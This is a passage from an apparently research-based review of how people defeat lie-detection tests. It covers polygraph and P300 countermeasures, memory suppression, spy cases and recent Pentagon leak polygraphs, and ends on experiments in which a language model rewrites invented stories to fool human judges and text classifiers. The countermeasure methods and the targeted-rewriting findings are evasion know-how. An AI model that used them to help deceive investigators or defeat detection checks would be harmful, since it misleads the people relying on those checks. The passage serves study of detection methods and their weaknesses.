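The extra channels correct the result in the second row but not in the fourth. In the third row, breathing and heart rate still point to recognition, but averaging them with the altered skin response hides it. An examiner who knew about the alteration would ignore the skin channel, but a mental countermeasure gives no outward sign.

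Japan is the only country whose police routinely use the concealed information test, and its examiners measure several physiological responses partly to guard against countermeasures. About 100 examiners carry out some 5,000 tests a year. Since 2003 their equipment has recorded skin conductance, heart rate, pulse volume and breathing together. Examiners also watch for frequent movements, sighs and sniffing, and tell the examinee to stop if these look deliberate. As of 2012 they did not use special movement sensors. Before the real test, each examinee memorises a number on a card, and the examiner checks which measures react most to that number.

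These precautions are sensible, but Matsuda and colleagues report no field data on how well they work against countermeasures. Their paper does give detection rates for single channels, from a study by Kobayashi and colleagues of 38 people who were later confirmed by investigation to have known the true details. On a single question, the skin response detected recognition 52.5 per cent of the time, heart rate 49.5 per cent, breathing 38.1 per cent and pulse volume 26.2 per cent. An examiner who relied only on breathing, because it resists mental tactics, would have missed more than 60 per cent of these cases on any one question. Real tests should do better because they use several questions and all four channels.

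Field data from Israel also support measuring more than one bodily response. Ben-Shakhar describes two studies of criminal cases there. A test based on the skin response alone missed 42 per cent of guilty people, and a test that added breathing missed 20 per cent. But both studies used only about two questions per case, and examiners ran the tests straight after a comparison question test, which may have dulled the responses. Nobody knows how many of the missed suspects used countermeasures.

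### Countermeasures to the P300 test

Many researchers hoped that brain signals would resist countermeasures. The P300 is a brain wave, recorded from the scalp about 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus, that grows when a person recognises the stimulus as significant. David Lykken, who invented the concealed information test, argued in 1998 that countermeasures were unlikely to work against a signal that appears so soon after the stimulus. Murphy and Rissman (2020), in *Evidence of memory from brain data*, say that much of the forensic appeal of brain tests rests on the same assumption, that brain activity is more automatic and harder to control consciously than sweating or breathing.

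In the original P300 test, words appear on a screen one at a time, about three seconds apart. One in six is a true detail, such as the stolen object, and four in six are false details of the same kind. The rest are "targets", false details for which the subject must press a different button, so the examiner can check whether the subject is paying attention. The true detail is just another irrelevant word to an innocent person, but to a guilty person it is both rare and meaningful, so it produces a large P300.

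A single recording is too noisy to show the difference, so the computer compares averages. It takes a random sample of the subject's responses to the true detail and another of the responses to the false ones, then finds the difference between the two averages. It repeats this 100 times. If the results show with 90 per cent confidence that the true detail produced the larger wave, the test reports recognition.

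*Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information*, a 2004 paper by Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues, showed that Lykken had been too optimistic. In its first experiment, students stole a ring or a list of grades and were then tested on six details of the theft. The test detected nine of the 11 guilty students who had no training, but only two of another 11 who had learned to make small secret responses, such as an imperceptible finger press, to the false details.

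The tactic gives the false details a meaning of their own, so the true detail is no longer the rare meaningful item and the waves become more alike. Distraction doesn't have this effect. Sasaki and colleagues found in 2002 that counting backward by sevens did little against a P300 test, and Rosenfeld and colleagues saw the same in a pilot study. But counting backward had worked against the comparison question test in the 1994 experiment and had weakened the skin-response version of the concealed information test in the one published in 1996. As with sedatives, distraction probably has to affect some items more than others to change the verdict.

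The second experiment tested the same students in three successive weeks, with their own birth date as the true detail. The test detected 12 of 13 students in the first week, when they knew nothing about countermeasures, and six of 12 in the second, when they used them. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance. When the same recordings were scored by a different method, the detection rate fell significantly, from 69 to 25 per cent.

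In the third week the researchers told the students to stop using the countermeasure, but the test still detected only seven of the 12. The other five produced brain waves like those of an innocent person, with a large response to the targets and almost none to their own birthday. Boredom with the test probably doesn't explain this, because a comparison group that never learned the countermeasure also took the test three times, and it still detected nine of those ten people in the third week. Practising a countermeasure may therefore change later results even when the subject is no longer doing anything an examiner could catch.

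The countermeasure left one sign, which was slower reaction times. In the second week, most students took more than twice as long to press the button after a false detail, presumably because they had to remember which secret response went with it. These times did not overlap with those from the first week. But in the third week they had returned to normal, so they did not help detect the five who passed. In the six-detail experiment, the reaction times of trained and untrained students overlapped too much to identify individuals.

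### The Complex Trial Protocol

Rosenfeld's laboratory then redesigned the test. In the older version, people had to decide whether each word was a target, and the examiner hoped they would also notice whether it was the true detail. Rosenfeld, Labkovsky and colleagues (2008), in *The Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)*, reasoned that the first task took attention from the second and so made the P300 to the true detail smaller.

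The Complex Trial Protocol separates seeing a detail from deciding whether a stimulus is a target. A true or false detail appears, and the subject presses the same button for either to acknowledge having seen it. More than a second later, a second stimulus appears, and the subject decides whether it is a target. Every 20 to 30 trials, the examiner stops and asks what the last item was, which discourages people from looking without reading.

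The researchers gave their subjects every advantage. Twelve advanced students learned the secret responses several days ahead, knew which false details they would see, and understood why the tactic ought to work. The true details were facts such as their mother's first name or their home town, with a different kind of fact each week. The results differed sharply from those of 2004:

| Number detected | Week 1: no countermeasure | Week 2: countermeasure | Week 3: no countermeasure |
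|---|---|---|---|
| Older test, one true detail (2004) | 12 of 13 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Complex Trial Protocol (2008) | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Results were similar in a second group of 12, whom an agency recruited from the Chicago public. The test detected at least 92 per cent of them, both with and without the countermeasure. It wrongly flagged 0 to 8 per cent of 12 innocent people, depending on the scoring.

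The test resisted countermeasures less well under a stricter scoring rule. The usual rule compares the wave for the true detail with the average for the false ones, so a test can indicate recognition even when a false detail drew a bigger wave. When the researchers required the true detail to draw a bigger wave than every false one, the test detected eight of the 12 students in the countermeasure week. It detected ten when they relied on reaction times to exclude false details on which a student seemed to have used a countermeasure.

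They attribute the improvement to attention. A subject who plans to respond secretly to the false details has to check whether each item is one of them, and so looks more closely at the true detail too. When people used countermeasures, the P300 to the true detail grew in the new test, whereas it had shrunk in the old one because deciding about targets took up some of the same attention.

Two features of the 2008 experiments could have made the test look better than it is. A target followed the true detail half the time but false details much less often, so guilty people might have learned to watch for the true detail because it predicted a target rather than because of its meaning. The subjects also made a secret response to every false detail, so the true one stood out as the only detail without a response. The next experiment from the same laboratory removed both problems.

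### Losing the reaction-time sign

As in 2004, countermeasures slowed people down. All the subjects in the 2008 experiments responded more slowly in the countermeasure week than in the first, including the one who beat the brain-wave test under every method of analysis. An examiner in the field would have no earlier session without countermeasures for comparison. But the subjects also tended to respond more slowly to false details than to true ones, the reverse of the normal pattern, and an examiner can look for that within a single test.

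Sokolovsky, Rothenberg and colleagues (2011) soon found a way around this second defence. In *A novel countermeasure against the reaction time index of countermeasure use*, they reported that changing the timing of the secret response removed the delay that had revealed countermeasure use. People who used the new version had reaction times indistinguishable from those of people who used no countermeasure. The researchers, who had promoted reaction time as a way to catch people using countermeasures, called the discovery "most disappointing".

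The P300 test still detected 11 of these 13 people, or 85 per cent. In the other two groups, one without a countermeasure and one with the older version, it detected 10 of 12 and 11 of 12, though the paper's abstract and main text differ on which group was which. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 11 of 13 runs from roughly 58 to 96 per cent, so a substantial loss of accuracy is still possible. The experiment had no innocent group, so it could not measure a false positive rate.

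Losing reaction time as a sign of countermeasures matters even if the P300 remains accurate. An examiner could have used the sign to mark some of the undetected people as uncooperative. Without it, the two people the P300 missed would pass. *P900* (Meixner, Labkovsky and colleagues, 2013) proposed a replacement, a later brain wave that appeared after false details unless people used countermeasures on them. If this wave proves reliable, its absence could reveal which items a subject has countered. But subjects could learn about this sign too, as they could with reaction time.

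Most of this evidence comes from Rosenfeld's laboratory. Murphy and Rissman note that it produced the bulk of the peer-reviewed research on memory detection from scalp recordings. In 2012, Ben-Shakhar called for other laboratories to replicate the finding that the protocol resists countermeasures. Lukács and colleagues published the first independent study in 2016. They corroborated earlier findings but also pointed out vulnerabilities. Rosenfeld (2019), in *P300 in detecting concealed information and deception*, describes the protocol only as "a possible approach" to the problem of countermeasures.

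### Suppressing the memory

A subject might try to keep the memory from coming to mind, which would weaken the signal rather than raise the baseline as secret responses do. Bergström and colleagues tested this in 2013 by asking people to suppress their memory of a mock crime while they looked at reminders of it. The participants' memory-related brain responses became significantly smaller, which allowed some guilty people to escape detection.

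This is a more basic challenge because P300 tests assume that a reminder of the crime triggers recognition involuntarily. If people can partly prevent this, an examiner can't conclude from a small response that the memory is absent. The tactic also involves no secret response to the false details, so the examiner would have no reason to expect the delays that gave away the students in 2004.

### Adding a second brain signal

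In *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain-based feedback concealed information test* (2022), Zheng, Cheng and colleagues tried to add a signal that doesn't depend on recognition. After each answer, the screen showed the participant "+4" for appearing truthful or "−2" for appearing to lie. Someone hiding something should care more about the feedback on the true detail than about the feedback on the other details, and this concern should produce a second P300, in response to the feedback.

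The experiment had 90 participants in three equal groups: innocent people, people who had stolen a ring, and thieves who used a mental countermeasure on two of the four false details. The AUROC for telling each group of thieves from the innocent people was as follows:

| Signal | No countermeasure | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| P300 to the detail | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| P300 to the feedback | 0.80 | 0.86 |
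| All signals combined | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Countermeasures did not noticeably weaken the response to the feedback, and its apparent rise from 0.80 to 0.86 is well within the range of chance. ("All signals" includes a third, earlier wave after the feedback, which was weaker but also barely changed.) The last row gives a real example of the problem with averaging. Combining the signals gave the best result when nobody used a countermeasure, but when people did, the combination was worse than the feedback signal alone because it included the damaged signal.

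The study does not establish that the feedback signal resists countermeasures. Participants used their countermeasure on the details and were not taught one for the feedback. The statistical evidence that the countermeasure had no effect on the feedback signal was also weak. A more serious problem is that the feedback was fake. The computer chose "+4" or "−2" at random for every item except the target, and the researchers thought it might be very important for participants to believe the verdicts were real. Someone who has read the paper knows the verdicts are fake and may care less about them.

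### Brain scans and eye movements

Countermeasures can also reduce the accuracy of tests that use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Ben-Shakhar cites a 2011 experiment by Ganis and colleagues in which detection fell from 100 per cent to 33 per cent when subjects used countermeasures. In 2019, Hsu and colleagues found that purely mental countermeasures significantly reduced accuracy when the analysis concentrated on selected brain regions. The reduction was not significant when the analysis covered the whole brain, but accuracy there was fairly low even without countermeasures.

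In the few studies that classified individuals, scans detected about 86 per cent of people with concealed knowledge and cleared about 92 per cent of those without it. Ben-Shakhar points out that P300 tests and combinations of bodily measures do about as well, and he doubts that such a complex and expensive method is of much use in the field. The results on countermeasures give no reason to think that scans justify their cost by being harder to beat.

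A test based on eye movements resisted countermeasures better. *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces* describes a task in which people look at faces, some of them familiar, and briefly memorize them. Individual feedback on performance was an effective way to train participants to thwart the test, but a statistical classifier could still detect concealed familiarity, even in the group with the strictest countermeasure. In an earlier experiment by Lancry-Dayan and colleagues, people who tried to look at all the faces equally also reduced the difference in how they viewed familiar and unfamiliar ones, but detection remained good. A countermeasure can evidently remove most of the difference its user is targeting and leave others that a classifier can find.

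### What made some designs sturdier?

The more resistant tests differ in how much they depend on the subject's ignorance. Reaction time worked as a warning sign until the researchers found a way around it. The feedback signal may work only on people who believe the feedback. There is better evidence that breathing and heart rate resist countermeasures, since they withstood one designed to affect them, but they are less sensitive than the skin response in ordinary use. Police who relied on them alone would miss more of the many suspects who use no countermeasure.

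The Complex Trial Protocol offers the best evidence that a test can still work on subjects who understand it. The students in 2008 knew how the test worked and what they were trying to change, and it still caught most of them. If the researchers' explanation is right, trying to evade the test draws attention to the true detail and so strengthens the response the test measures, which would protect the test even when its method is public.

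This resistance to countermeasures may not extend to real crimes. The subjects in the 2008 and 2011 experiments were concealing facts such as their surname or birthday, which they could hardly fail to recognise. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite evidence that the older P300 tests detect details of a mock crime less readily than personal facts. A burglar who barely noticed the colour of the paper lining a drawer may produce only a small response to it, which a much weaker countermeasure could hide.

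## What do people try without training, and does it help?

In the experiments so far, researchers told people which countermeasure to use. Most people who take a real polygraph test get no such help, and many improvise what researchers call spontaneous countermeasures. These countermeasures seem to do little for guilty people and may harm innocent ones.

### What people try

Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, studied 65 people from four mock-crime experiments, who could win cash if the comparison question test found them truthful. Sixty per cent of the guilty participants said they had tried to beat the test, mostly by relaxing or controlling their breathing. None of those who tried passed as truthful, and trying did not make inconclusive results more common. Relaxation probably fails, as sedatives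 do, because it lowers responses to both the relevant and the comparison questions.

Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001) found many more attempts in their larger experiment. Half of their 192 participants stole an envelope containing one dollar from an office door, while the other half only delivered an envelope. Everyone could earn a one-dollar bonus by passing the test. Afterwards, an assistant asked what they had done to influence it. Of the 96 guilty people, 86 (89.6 per cent) had tried something, and so had 44 of the 96 innocent people (45.8 per cent). The paper's table, however, implies that 52 innocent people (54 per cent) had done so.

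Mental tactics were the most common. Some participants told themselves that taking the dollar wasn't theft because the study had required it, and others imagined being somewhere else. Altered breathing came next. Physical tactics, which had worked for trained subjects, were rare, and this may be why guilty participants gained so little.

Guilty people who tried countermeasures did not score significantly differently from guilty people who tried nothing. The comparison is imprecise because only ten guilty people tried nothing. But those who tried countermeasures scored slightly more deceptive, so a large undetected benefit is unlikely.

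The difference was large for innocent people. On the examiners' scale, where a positive total points to truthfulness, innocent people who tried no countermeasures averaged 4.55, and those who tried any averaged −3.91. The researchers concluded that such efforts are likely counterproductive.

Trying to beat the test could plausibly backfire. If someone concentrates on staying calm when the examiner asks about the theft, the effort itself may strengthen their response to the relevant question.

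The experiment doesn't prove this, because participants chose whether to try anything. An innocent woman who felt her heart race at the question about the theft would have had a worse chart and more reason to try something. The assistant also told participants their results in the debriefing that covered countermeasures, and those who had just learned they had failed may have been more likely to recall an attempt. The paper compares average scores rather than verdicts, so it doesn't show how many innocent people would have failed because of what they did.

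It is also unclear how often innocent people make such attempts. In the 1988 study, none reported any. In a later mock job-screening experiment by Otter-Henderson and colleagues, 30 per cent did, though the attempts had no significant effect on their results. That experiment used the relevant-irrelevant test, a different format that compares accusatory questions with neutral ones. By 2001, websites were selling advice on beating the polygraph, so innocent people may have become more wary of the test. But the experiments also differed in their participants and procedures, which could explain the difference just as well.

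### Why attempts by innocent people matter

Figures from Honts, Amato and Gordon contradict the view, which many polygraph examiners have held, that a countermeasure is a sign of guilt. The researchers quote a police sergeant who testified in an Ohio trial in 1999 that people use countermeasures "only … for one reason, and that's to cover deception".

Suppose an examiner could tell which of the 192 participants had tried a countermeasure, and called those people liars. The examiner would be right about 86 people and wrong about 44, so about a third of the accusations would be false. Almost half of the innocent people would fail. Trying a countermeasure is some evidence of guilt, because guilty people did so about twice as often as innocent people, but it is much weaker evidence than the sergeant supposed.

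Even a perfect countermeasure detector would flag both innocent people trying to help themselves and guilty people trying to avoid detection. Examiners now miss most of these attempts, so if an agency counts any countermeasure as a failed test, a better detector could increase the number of innocent people who fail. The researchers recommend that examiners stop treating attempted countermeasures as deception, and the evidence supports this recommendation.

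### Knowing about the test and practising against it

Information about the polygraph is easy to find, but hands-on coaching is much rarer, so it matters whether people can beat the test just by reading about it. In Rovner's 1986 experiment on the comparison question test, detailed information without expert coaching had no effect on accuracy. This suggests that coaching adds something a written explanation does not, such as feedback or practice at timing a response.

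Practice may matter less for other tests. In a concealed information test by Ben-Shakhar and Dolev, recalling emotional memories weakened the skin response whether or not participants had rehearsed. However, the experimenters had given them a specific tactic, which is more than most people would get from a general description of how a test works.

Lykken, however, said he had sent information to an Ohio prison inmate, who used it to help other inmates beat the prison's polygraph tests. Honts, Amato and Gordon report this anecdote but note that research has not consistently supported such stories. If it is true, the inmates may have practised on each other, which would make it evidence for coaching rather than for reading alone.

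### Who uses countermeasures most?

Elaad and Zvi looked for personality traits that predict how often people use countermeasures. In the earlier studies they reviewed, researchers told participants exactly where to use a tactic, but real suspects don't get such instructions. Elaad and Zvi instead let participants decide whether and how often to use one.

Experimenters gave 241 Israeli students a fictional murder case. Some students learned that they were the murderer and read six details, such as the restaurant where the crime took place and the hat the killer left behind. They then took a concealed information test. The experimenters told 120 of these "murderers" that they might confuse the polygraph by answering "yes" to some of the false details, which would make those answers lies too. A comparison group of 41 "murderers" did not receive this suggestion.

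The guilty students who received the suggestion used the tactic an average of 14 times, out of at least 48 opportunities. Innocent students who received a similar suggestion used it about seven times. Among the guilty, those who scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire used it more often (a correlation of 0.32). People who rated themselves as good liars also used it somewhat more (0.21).

Among students with course credit at stake, guilty people who were more narcissistic tended to use the tactic more often. But narcissism explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how often they used it, so an examiner could not use it to predict what a particular suspect will do. It also did not make people harder to catch, since narcissistic students showed about the same bodily responses to the true details as everyone else.

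It's less clear whether the tactic worked. On average, the extra response to the true detail shrank significantly in the skin and finger-pulse measures but not in breathing. But the AUROC fell only from 0.81 to 0.78 for the skin response and from 0.81 to 0.74 for the finger pulse, and neither drop was statistically significant. Students who could use the tactic also felt little more successful at hiding the details, rating their success at 47 out of 100, compared with 45 for those who couldn't.

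The researchers suggested the tactic, so the experiment does not quite show what people do spontaneously. The tactic was also audible, so an examiner who hears a suspect claim that four different restaurants were the murder scene will know something is wrong.

### Spies who passed

The best-documented failure of polygraph screening is the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. He passed a routine test in May 1986 and another in April 1991. The FBI did not arrest him until February 1994.

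According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 report, in the first test Ames consistently reacted as if he were lying when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had "pitched" him (asked him to work for it). Ames explained that his job involved pitching Soviet officials, that a recent defector might have identified him to the Soviets, and that he worried about being pitched in Rome, his next posting. The examiner concluded that talking about these worries had relieved them, ran the questions again and passed him, describing him as "bright [and] direct", and the examiner's supervisors agreed.

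When the FBI reviewed the charts in June 1993, it concluded that nobody had ever resolved the response to the "pitch" question, and it saw significant signs of deception on questions about disclosing classified material. If the FBI was right, the polygraph recorded a suspicious response and the examiner dismissed it. But the FBI was already investigating Ames by then, and people who expect deception may find it in an ambiguous recording.

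The CIA Inspector General found weaknesses in the agency's polygraph methods but placed more of the blame on poor communication. Nobody told the examiners before Ames's 1991 test that a background investigation had raised questions about his spending, or that he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Investigators later caught him by matching his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official and finding a note to the Russians in his household rubbish.

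Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba while working as an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, also passed at least one polygraph test, according to her lawyer. Johnson (2002) reported that the government still planned to use the polygraph to check her honesty when it debriefed her (*Cuban spy passed polygraph at least once*). According to AntiPolygraph.org, a campaigning website, she took the test in March 1994 and had received countermeasure training in Cuba before joining the agency in 1985 (*Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph*).

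Even if Montes had this training, it may not be why she passed, because the polygraph also misses people who do nothing to resist it. A test that catches 85 of every 100 untrained liars misses the other 15, and their charts may look no different from those of someone who used a countermeasure well. Showing that training made the difference would require knowing what Montes did during the test and what her chart would have looked like otherwise. The Senate committee's account of Ames's first test mentions no physical or mental tactic, only plausible explanations and an examiner who accepted them.

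These cases also don't show how often spies pass the test. They are famous because investigators caught the spies in other ways. The count leaves out spies who haven't been caught, people who failed the test and never got the job, and people who decided not to spy because they feared the test. Even a complete list of spies who passed the test would not give a pass rate without the number of spies who took it.

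### The confession problem

Researchers would get a better estimate from a large sample of real examinations, but they need to know who was lying. In criminal cases, they often rely on confessions, but examiners are less likely to press a suspect to confess if the suspect has passed.

In this invented example, the police test 100 guilty suspects:

| Guilty suspects | Failed the test | Passed the test |
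|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 60 | 40 |
| Number who later confessed | 30 | 1 |

The test caught 60 of the 100 guilty people, but a researcher who studies only the confirmed cases will find 31 guilty people, 30 of whom failed, and report that the test catches 97 per cent. If ten of the 40 who passed did so by using countermeasures, the study will include at most one of them, and probably none. Having other examiners rescore the charts without knowing the outcome does not remove the bias, because the original verdict has already influenced which charts are in the sample.

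Studies that use confessions to check test results can also miss errors involving innocent people. Suppose the police suspect two people of a theft and test the innocent one first. If he passes, they test the other, who fails and confesses, which confirms that the first result was correct. If he fails, they may concentrate on him and never test the thief. Without a confession, the study leaves out the case.

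Some confessions are also false. Undark's *Polygraphs Aren't Very Accurate. Are There Better Options?* (2026) describes work by the psychologists Ben Denkinger and William Iacono, who searched a US registry of people cleared of crimes after conviction. They found 56 who had taken a polygraph test during interrogation and then falsely confessed. The examiner had reached a definite verdict in 36 of these cases, and only eight of those verdicts were correct. These figures aren't an error rate for innocent people in general, because the researchers looked only at people who had confessed. But before the courts cleared these people, a field study could have counted each failed test followed by a false confession as a correct result.

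Iacono estimates that the test identifies 75 per cent of guilty people and clears only about 57 per cent of truthful ones. That is a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent, much less impressive than the median AUROC of 0.89 in the field studies that the National Research Council reviewed. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a biased sample could account for part of the difference.

Screening is even harder to evaluate because there may be no known crime and nobody investigates most of the people who pass.

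### The leak investigations of 2025 and 2026

US agencies have recently used the polygraph widely to look for people who talk to journalists. In 2025, FBI director Kash Patel ordered tests for more than two dozen current and former members of his security detail and for other employees. The Department of Homeland Security has also tested many of its staff.

In the summer of 2026, investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, the military officers and civilians who support the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They were responding to a series of press reports that the Iran war had depleted US munitions. Swan, Entous and Haberman report in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that the examiners asked people whether they had disclosed classified information to the press or provided information about munitions stocks. CBS News'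 *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* cites two sources who said that nobody failed the questions about leaking.

In late October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's director of strategy. *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says* (Caputo and Novelly, 2026) describes an internal report stating that Sylvia admitted leaking to two reporters. A US official told Caputo and Novelly that Sylvia made the admission after failing four polygraph tests. *Fired general accused of being source for Wall Street Journal, NYT* (Caputo, 2026) adds that he made the admissions in two recorded interviews and that the Justice Department was investigating.

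Other accounts differ. An official quoted in CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws* mentioned three failed tests, and two other Pentagon sources disputed that Sylvia had leaked classified information. *The New York Times* reported that he had spoken to at least one journalist but denied sharing anything classified. It is unclear whether he was among the people tested in the summer.

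If the internal report is right, failed tests led to an admission in this case. The case would also illustrate the confession problem. Researchers doing a field study could count Sylvia as a liar whom the test had caught, but they would probably have no way of knowing whether anybody who passed in the summer was also a leaker.

The Pentagon is also modernising the polygraph itself. Defense News' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) puts the project's budget at $31 million, which includes scoring algorithms, thermal imaging and other contactless sensors. In July, an official said that the AI models involved were trained mainly on volunteers in laboratory studies. In late September, the agency in charge said its current work does not include large language models or the analysis of faces and voices. Data from laboratory volunteers may include few examples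 of people determined to beat the algorithms. Unless the developers also test the algorithms on such people, their accuracy on volunteers will be weak evidence of how well they find spies.

### Deterrence and admissions

Many defenders of screening would accept much of this but reply that it misses the point. They think the polygraph is useful because people tell the truth when they expect it to catch them, and because that expectation deters some people from wrongdoing.

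There is good evidence that people make admissions during polygraph tests. O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, draws on 27 years at the CIA and about a dozen tests of his own. He doubts the polygraph's value as a measuring instrument, but reports that applicants have volunteered undeclared relationships, old drug use and minor security breaches after an examiner mentioned an anomaly on the chart. In 2014, the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies found that agencies had failed to tell law enforcement about some of the crimes their employees had admitted during polygraph tests (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2014). Investigators can often check admissions like these, so learning of an undeclared foreign bank account, for example, is useful even if the chart that prompted the admission was meaningless.

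There is less evidence for deterrence, and some of it comes from Ames. He told investigators that he might not have decided to spy in 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph test the following year. His previous test had been in 1976, and the Inspector General lists his lack of concern about another one among the factors that made it easier for him to spy. A convicted spy's account of what might have stopped him is weak evidence, but it's plausible that regular tests would discourage some people, especially those only considering a first offence.

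It is unclear how much the polygraph adds to an ordinary interview, since some applicants would have made the same admissions to a skilled interviewer without sensors. The pressure can also do harm. US police may tell suspects that they are failing the test when they are not, which can lead innocent people to confess. O'Neill warns that leak investigations may make officials who have done nothing wrong less candid.

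Deterrence and admissions depend on people believing the test works, and examiners encourage that belief. In the 2001 experiment, the examiner ran a practice test in which participants lied about a number, then told every one of them that the instrument had shown a highly distinct reaction to the lie. In November 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*, a Justice Department official gave political appointees 48 hours to confess to leaking or possibly face a polygraph. A threat like this can produce a confession before any test begins, but it will work less well on someone who has read the research or already passed a test while lying. Ames was "tremendously worried" before his test in 1986, but he passed and went on spying for more than seven years.

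## Can verbal lie detection survive rewritten lies?

Someone trying to beat a polygraph test has to alter a bodily response as it happens, but someone who submits a written statement can revise it before anyone assesses it. A language model can now make those revisions in seconds.

### Why true accounts should read differently

Most verbal tests assume that people describe a remembered event differently from an invented one. Memories contain sights, sounds, places and times, so true accounts should have more of these details. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, review two established ways of scoring accounts. Criteria-Based Content Analysis grew out of work on children's testimony about sexual abuse and lists 19 features that should be more common in true statements, such as unexpected complications and unprompted corrections. Reality Monitoring counts sensory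 details and details of place and time.

Liars also have a reason to leave details out. People tend to believe detailed stories, but details can also give an investigator something to check. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* suggests that liars get around this by adding details that nobody can check. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* describes a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons that only partly supports this idea. Truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, but liars did not give more uncheckable ones. The verifiability approach therefore counts details that somebody could check, such as a named companion, a card payment or a walk past a security camera.

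These methods are only moderately accurate even when nobody is trying to beat them. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 text classifiers and estimated their accuracy at 74.4 per cent. Newer language models have not improved accuracy. Scoring by hand with either of the two older methods is about 70 per cent accurate, and counting checkable details alone is about 60 per cent accurate. Accuracy was nearly five percentage points lower for classifiers tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, and fewer than a quarter of the classifiers in the review were tested this way.

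### Telling liars what assessors look for

Coaching can defeat Criteria-Based Content Analysis. In a 2000 experiment by Vrij, Kneller and Mann, liars who had learned about several of the criteria gave statements that resembled those of truth tellers.

With the verifiability approach, warning people about the test made lies easier to detect rather than harder. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *The verifiability approach*, collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not. They told half of the participants beforehand that someone would consider whether their details could be verified. Truth tellers responded by including more checkable details, but liars did not. Honest people can easily supply such details, whereas a liar who names a friend as a witness has to worry that someone will call the friend.

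An independent replication by Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, found a smaller difference. The researchers warned all 72 participants. Truth tellers gave an average of 7.2 checkable details and liars 3.8, compared with 17.9 and 7.0 among the people warned in the original experiment. If the counts follow bell curves, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.64 in the replication and 0.79 in the original. In both experiments, counting all the details distinguished truth tellers from liars better than counting only the checkable ones.

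Verschuere and colleagues had no unwarned group, so they could not test whether the warning itself helps. Fewer than half of their participants thought the interviewer was likely to check anything, so the warning may work better in a real investigation. But they also point to a review of 13 earlier reports on the approach, each of which had at least one of the approach's inventors as an author.

Knowing the criteria doesn't always help liars, even when nobody threatens to check the facts. In *The Efficacy of Using Countermeasures in a Model Statement Interview*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2020) asked 201 students in Lebanon, Mexico and South Korea to describe a trip to a city. The liars had never been there and had 20 minutes to research it online. Some participants then read about the interview technique, the kinds of detail that assessors count, or both. One such detail is a complication,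 like broken air conditioning in the hotel. The researchers predicted that liars who read about both would have the best chance of sounding truthful, but truth tellers still gave more details and more complications than liars, by about the same margin as when participants got no information.

Perhaps these liars knew what a true story should contain but could not give a convincing account in an interview. Rovner's polygraph experiment showed a similar gap between information and skill. A language model might supply the missing skill, at least for a written statement.

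### Rewriting for a particular judge

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested whether verbal lie detection survives rewritten lies, using 243 true and 262 invented stories. The writers of the true stories each described a memorable event from the previous six months and summarised it in two or three sentences. Other people used these summaries to write the invented stories, as if the events had happened to them. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the invented stories to look truthful and left the true ones unchanged.

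In the first experiment, the rewriting was meant to fool people. Some human judges rated how truthful each story was, and did no better than chance even on the originals. Others rated only how detailed each story was. Their ratings distinguished true stories from false ones slightly but significantly better than chance on the originals, but not significantly better after the rewriting. Two classifiers were less affected by the rewriting. A simple one, which counts words and short phrases regardless of their order, stayed at 64 to 65 per cent accuracy. Another, based on a language model, fell from 78 per cent to 71 or 77 per cent, depending on the version of the rewriting.

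In the second experiment, the rewriting model targeted either human judges or the simple classifier. The researchers told it that people would judge the stories by their detail, or they explained how the classifier worked, including which words influenced it most.

| Judge | Original lies | Lies rewritten for people | Lies rewritten for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rating detail (AUROC) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
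| Simple classifier (AUROC) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Simple classifier (accuracy) | 64% | 63% | 51% |

Each judge fell to chance when the rewriting was aimed at it and performed about as well as before when the rewriting was aimed at the other. Across both experiments, the classifiers' accuracy on lies rewritten for people ranged from 63 to 77 per cent. (The paper's abstract puts the top of the range at 78, which is the better classifier's accuracy on the original stories.)

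An accuracy figure for rewritten lies is therefore incomplete without a description of what the rewriter knew. A classifier that still detects lies rewritten to sound honest may fail once a rewriter learns which words it relies on. An agency could get some protection by keeping its method secret or by using two tests that depend on different features. But companies already sell AI lie detectors, and a liar who can buy the same one can experiment with it. Kleinberg and colleagues did not try rewriting a story to fool both judges at once, so it is unclear how much protection a second test would give.

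Both targets were weak even without rewriting. The simple classifier flagged 54 per cent of the true stories as lies, and the people rating detail did only slightly better than chance. The researchers did not aim any rewriting at the better classifier, and the language model had only one attempt at each story, with no feedback.

### Ten attempts with feedback

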